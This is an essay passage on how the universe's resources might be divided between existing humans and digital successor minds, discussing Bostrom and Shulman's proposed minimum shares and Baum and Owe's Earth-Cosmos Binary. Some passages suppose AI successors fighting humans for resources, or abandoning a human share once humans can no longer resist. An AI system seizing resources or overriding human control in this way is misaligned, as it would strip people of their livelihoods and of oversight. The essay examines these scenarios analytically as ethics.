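The Sun gives off roughly two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. If eight billion people shared its whole output equally, each would have about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about two thousand times the energy humanity uses today. Under policy C, even if nobody left the solar system, each person would have about a fifth of humanity's present energy use.

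The Sun is also a tiny part of what might be available. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, cite estimates of 100 billion to a trillion stars in the Milky Way and the same range for the number of galaxies in the universe. Many of those galaxies are out of reach, but if a billion are accessible, with 100 billion stars each, there are 10^20 stars to divide. If each were as bright as the Sun, and human welfare rose with the logarithm of energy, starting from zero at the 100 watts a human body runs on, C would be about 88 per cent as good as A for humans. So Shulman and Bostrom's figure is not far-fetched if the resources of many galaxies are being divided, though it would be if only Earth's were.

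Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimums. The first is a fantastically good life for everyone. The second is that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10 per cent, and that this should be broadly distributed. They describe the case for each as plausible, but weaker than the case for the one before.

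If each of eight billion people received a quadrillionth of all resources, together they would receive 8 × 10^9 × 10^−15, or 0.0008 per cent. That is less than a twelfth of what policy C provides. The next table assumes 10^20 accessible stars.

| Minimum | Human share | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth each | 0.0008% | 100,000 |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 1.25 million |
| A tenth for humanity | 10% | 1.25 billion |

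A quadrillionth of all resources is a generous share only because the universe is so large. In the standing case, which has enough resources for only 100 trillion people, the same share is a tenth of T.

Bostrom and Shulman don't explain why the cases get weaker, but it makes sense that they would. A person can be worse off for lacking a fantastically good life. But a fractional share grows with the total resources available, whatever anyone could do with it. If astronomers discovered that twice as many galaxies were accessible, everyone's quadrillionth would double, although nobody would need more than before. A claim to a fraction therefore has to rest on something like ownership, equal division or an agreement.

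Population growth would also affect the minimums differently. With ten times as many people, giving each a quadrillionth would take 0.008 per cent in total, while each person's part of humanity's tenth would fall by 90 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman also think it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, perhaps more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation, since carrying out the wishes of the dead may benefit them.

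The tenth may take less from successors than it appears to, because Bostrom and Shulman speak of humanity controlling resources, and people can control far more than they could use on themselves. If humans used nine tenths of their portion to create and support successors, they would use only 1 per cent of the total on themselves. The other 9 per cent would still give humans a say in what kinds of successors came to exist.

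### Lives behind the percentages

A strict maximiser, who always wants the outcome with the most total welfare, has no reason to care how small these percentages are. Suppose a digital mind runs on 20 watts, as a human brain does. The Sun could then power about 2 × 10^25 of them at once, and the 100,000 stars that make up one person's quadrillionth could power 2 × 10^30. Letting one human have that minimum therefore means forgoing that many successors. Leaving successors all the other stars does not justify this loss, just as a government that let 10,000 people die could not excuse itself by pointing out that they were about a millionth of the world's population.

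People with person-affecting views will reject the comparison with the government. But someone who counts possible lives should prefer B to C whenever they can get either one by asking, and the bigger the universe, the more they would give up by choosing C.

Percentages do matter once there is a risk of failure. Suppose the alternative to C is a struggle that ends in B if the successors' side wins and in A if the human side wins. The maximiser should accept C unless the successors' side has more than a 99.99 per cent chance of winning. Someone who thinks C is 90 per cent as good as A, and B is worthless, should accept C unless the human side's chance exceeds 90 per cent. Both therefore do better by agreeing to C if the successors' chance is between 10 and 99.99 per cent. The size of the universe doesn't affect the maximiser's choice here, because it multiplies the possible gain and the possible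 loss by the same amount.

A larger human share narrows that range. If humans demanded a tenth of everything, the maximiser would do better to fight whenever the successors had more than a 90 per cent chance of winning. This is partly why modest demands are safer for humans.

### Uncertainty and bargaining

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to prefer C in advance: it hedges against moral error, reflects the variety of moral views people hold, and makes sense in terms of game theory or realpolitik. These reasons don't all support the same human share.

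The first consideration is moral error. Someone who isn't sure which moral theory is true could multiply what is at stake on each theory by the probability that the theory is right. In the standing case, moving the humans' 0.01 per cent to successors with a k of 1,000 would add as much welfare as ten trillion human lives at T. If the only thing that matters on the rival theory is the ten billion human lives this would end, the move has the higher expected value when total utilitarianism has more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. Someone using this method would therefore take everything from humans even if they were almost certain that total utilitarianism was false.

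That calculation assumes a human life has the same value on both theories, and it is not obvious what could justify that assumption. An alternative is to give each theory control of resources in proportion to its probability. A view that favours existing humans would then need a probability of only 0.01 per cent to secure policy C, and a probability of 10 per cent would secure a tenth of the universe. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the answer depends on how one handles the uncertainty. They find it more plausible that even someone who thinks successors would probably make better use of all the resources should favour giving existing humans something.

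This kind of uncertainty also leaves room for trade. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total views in population ethics are indifferent to where and when good things happen, so whatever influence those views have could mostly affect faraway galaxies in the distant future. Most humans presumably care a good deal about the solar system and the next few centuries. They could take nearby resources that are available soon and leave the remote ones to successors.

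Bargaining supports human claims less reliably. A contractarian might assign shares by asking what the parties would agree to, given what each could do without the other. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes perilously close to "might makes right", and that it gives no guidance to anyone who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. The human share would also depend on when the bargain was made. While humans alone decide whether to create successors, they could demand nearly everything. Once successors run the economy and its defences, humans may have nothing to offer in return for even 0.01 per cent.

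A settlement would therefore have to outlast the balance of power that produced it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design later minds. Bostrom and Shulman also describe "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties that distrust each other could build together to enforce an agreement permanently. They are less sure that AI would help the parties reach an agreement.

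Designing one party to approve of the terms is somewhat uncomfortable. Shulman and Bostrom think the arrangement would be easier to defend if digital minds endorsed it, but they also ask how people would feel about altering children's genes to instil particular dispositions. Elsewhere they accept that consent may not protect an AI's interests if somebody engineered the consent. A successor built to be content with 99.99 per cent might well be content with 50, so its contentment is weak evidence that either figure is fair.

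### A just claim or a sensible deal

Shulman and Bostrom present the protection of human property and privileges as defensible at least as a "wise practical compromise", whether or not it is ideal in fundamental moral theory. That defence holds only while successors have reasons to compromise. If they became rightly certain that total utilitarianism is true, and humans could no longer help or harm them, neither hedging nor bargaining would give them any reason to leave humans 0.01 per cent. If a strong form of prioritarianism were true instead, humans would keep their claim however weak they became. On suitable assumptions, group prioritarianism even supports leaving them 0.01 per cent as a matter of principle.

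A deal can also create new claims, however. If humans agreed to bring successors into existence on condition that humans kept a certain share, then taking that share back would break a promise as well as harm them. Bostrom and Shulman note that many moral theories count promise-keeping as a reason in its own right. Successors born afterwards would not have promised anything, though states commonly expect their citizens to honour treaties that earlier generations signed. So a share first agreed out of prudence might become a matter of justice. But the promise would explain only why successors should respect the agreed share, not why it should be that size, since it would be just as binding if the parties had agreed on a tenth as much or a hundred times as much.

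### Keeping the Earth

Baum and Owe propose an Earth-Cosmos Binary, which would preserve Earth and some region around it for humans and other life from Earth. The rest of the accessible cosmos would be devoted to "radical optimization", which means rearranging it to produce as much moral value as possible. For example, a planet might become one giant mind. They leave open what should count as valuable and how large the preserved region should be. It could be the solar system or even the entire Milky Way. They say that in 2014 Bostrom favoured preserving the Milky Way and filling the rest of the accessible universe with matter arranged for pleasure.

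This would take far less from successors than policy C. If 10^20 stars are accessible, C reserves 10^16 of them for humans. A preserved Milky Way with 100 billion stars would contain a hundred-thousandth as many, or about twelve for each person alive today, and a preserved solar system would contain one. But humans and other Earth life would give up expanding beyond the boundary.

The proposal also supports a human share in another way. Baum and Owe find the arguments against favouring any species for its own sake "absolutely compelling", and the preserve is for whales and forests as much as for people. They suggest that preservation may have real but limited value, which could outweigh the value of optimisation only on Earth, because it has a biosphere. Preserving Earth and optimising everywhere else would then be the best use of the universe rather than a compromise. That still wouldn't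 show that individual humans should have more than enough, since a well-run preserve could keep everyone at exactly T.

They also value the preserve as insurance. An AI told to maximise happiness might misunderstand and cover the cosmos with smiley faces, and a preserved Earth would still contain something of value. But for a strict maximiser, if optimising Earth would produce 1,000 times its present value, preserving it as insurance makes sense only when the chance of failure is above 99.9 per cent. The maximiser could also convert the other planets first, and convert Earth only after seeing the results. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with the case for optimising everything, and admit that they cannot definitively reject it.

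Baum and Owe's political argument is more persuasive. People who disagree about whether to replace humanity might go to war over it, possibly with nuclear weapons, and a division that both sides could accept would remove much of the reason to fight. It would also be fair in the sense that no participant had to accept something they objected to. But Baum and Owe recognise that most of those affected, including every future human and every being that optimisation would create, could not take part in deciding the division.

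### Galaxies and the permanent underclass

A dispute in 2026 raised some of the same questions about humans alone. That July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. It is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that the team moved the division of space out of the main text because they worried about how policymakers in Washington would react to reading about the kind of auction that decides who gets how many galaxies.

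The epilogue that includes some of this material drew separate objections. In it, people can trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, so the already rich can buy other people's galaxies and keep them permanently. Everyone else is still rich by the standards of 2026. Critics agreed that this would be a far better future than most, but did not accept that its permanent inequality was tolerable. They argued that the inequality that matters here is in lifespans rather than luxuries. If lifespan is proportional to energy, someone with a thousand galaxies can live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

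Others saw nothing wrong with such gaps as long as society was stable and everybody could enjoy what they had. Alexander had mocked the fear of a permanent underclass in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. If a few oligarchs took over, he wrote, the worst case would be owning a terraformed moon in a galaxy that belonged to Dario Amodei. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. But in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander had conceded that a handful of immortal trillionaires controlling most of the cosmos forever might "feel weird and bad".

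All of this concerns inequality among humans, who get about the same amount of life from a galaxy. Dividing galaxies more equally between them need not reduce the total amount of life. Moving galaxies from successors to humans would reduce it enormously, so a person can consistently condemn the epilogue and accept policy C. The critics' point about lifespans also counts against a larger human share, because a successor could get many more years of experience from the same galaxy. If human lifespans do rise in proportion to resources, C gives people 0.01 per cent of the life they could have had under A, not 90 per cent.

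The dispute is relevant to how humans divide whatever share they get. If policy C gave each person 100,000 T on average, but 1 per cent of people held 99 per cent of that, everyone else would average about 1,000 T. The critics' main remedy was to forbid people to sell, pledge or lease their portion. They pointed to Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received vouchers for state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few buyers took control. A similar ban would stop successors from buying out humanity one person at a time, but it would also prevent a person with 100,000 stars from exchanging most of them for something they wanted more.
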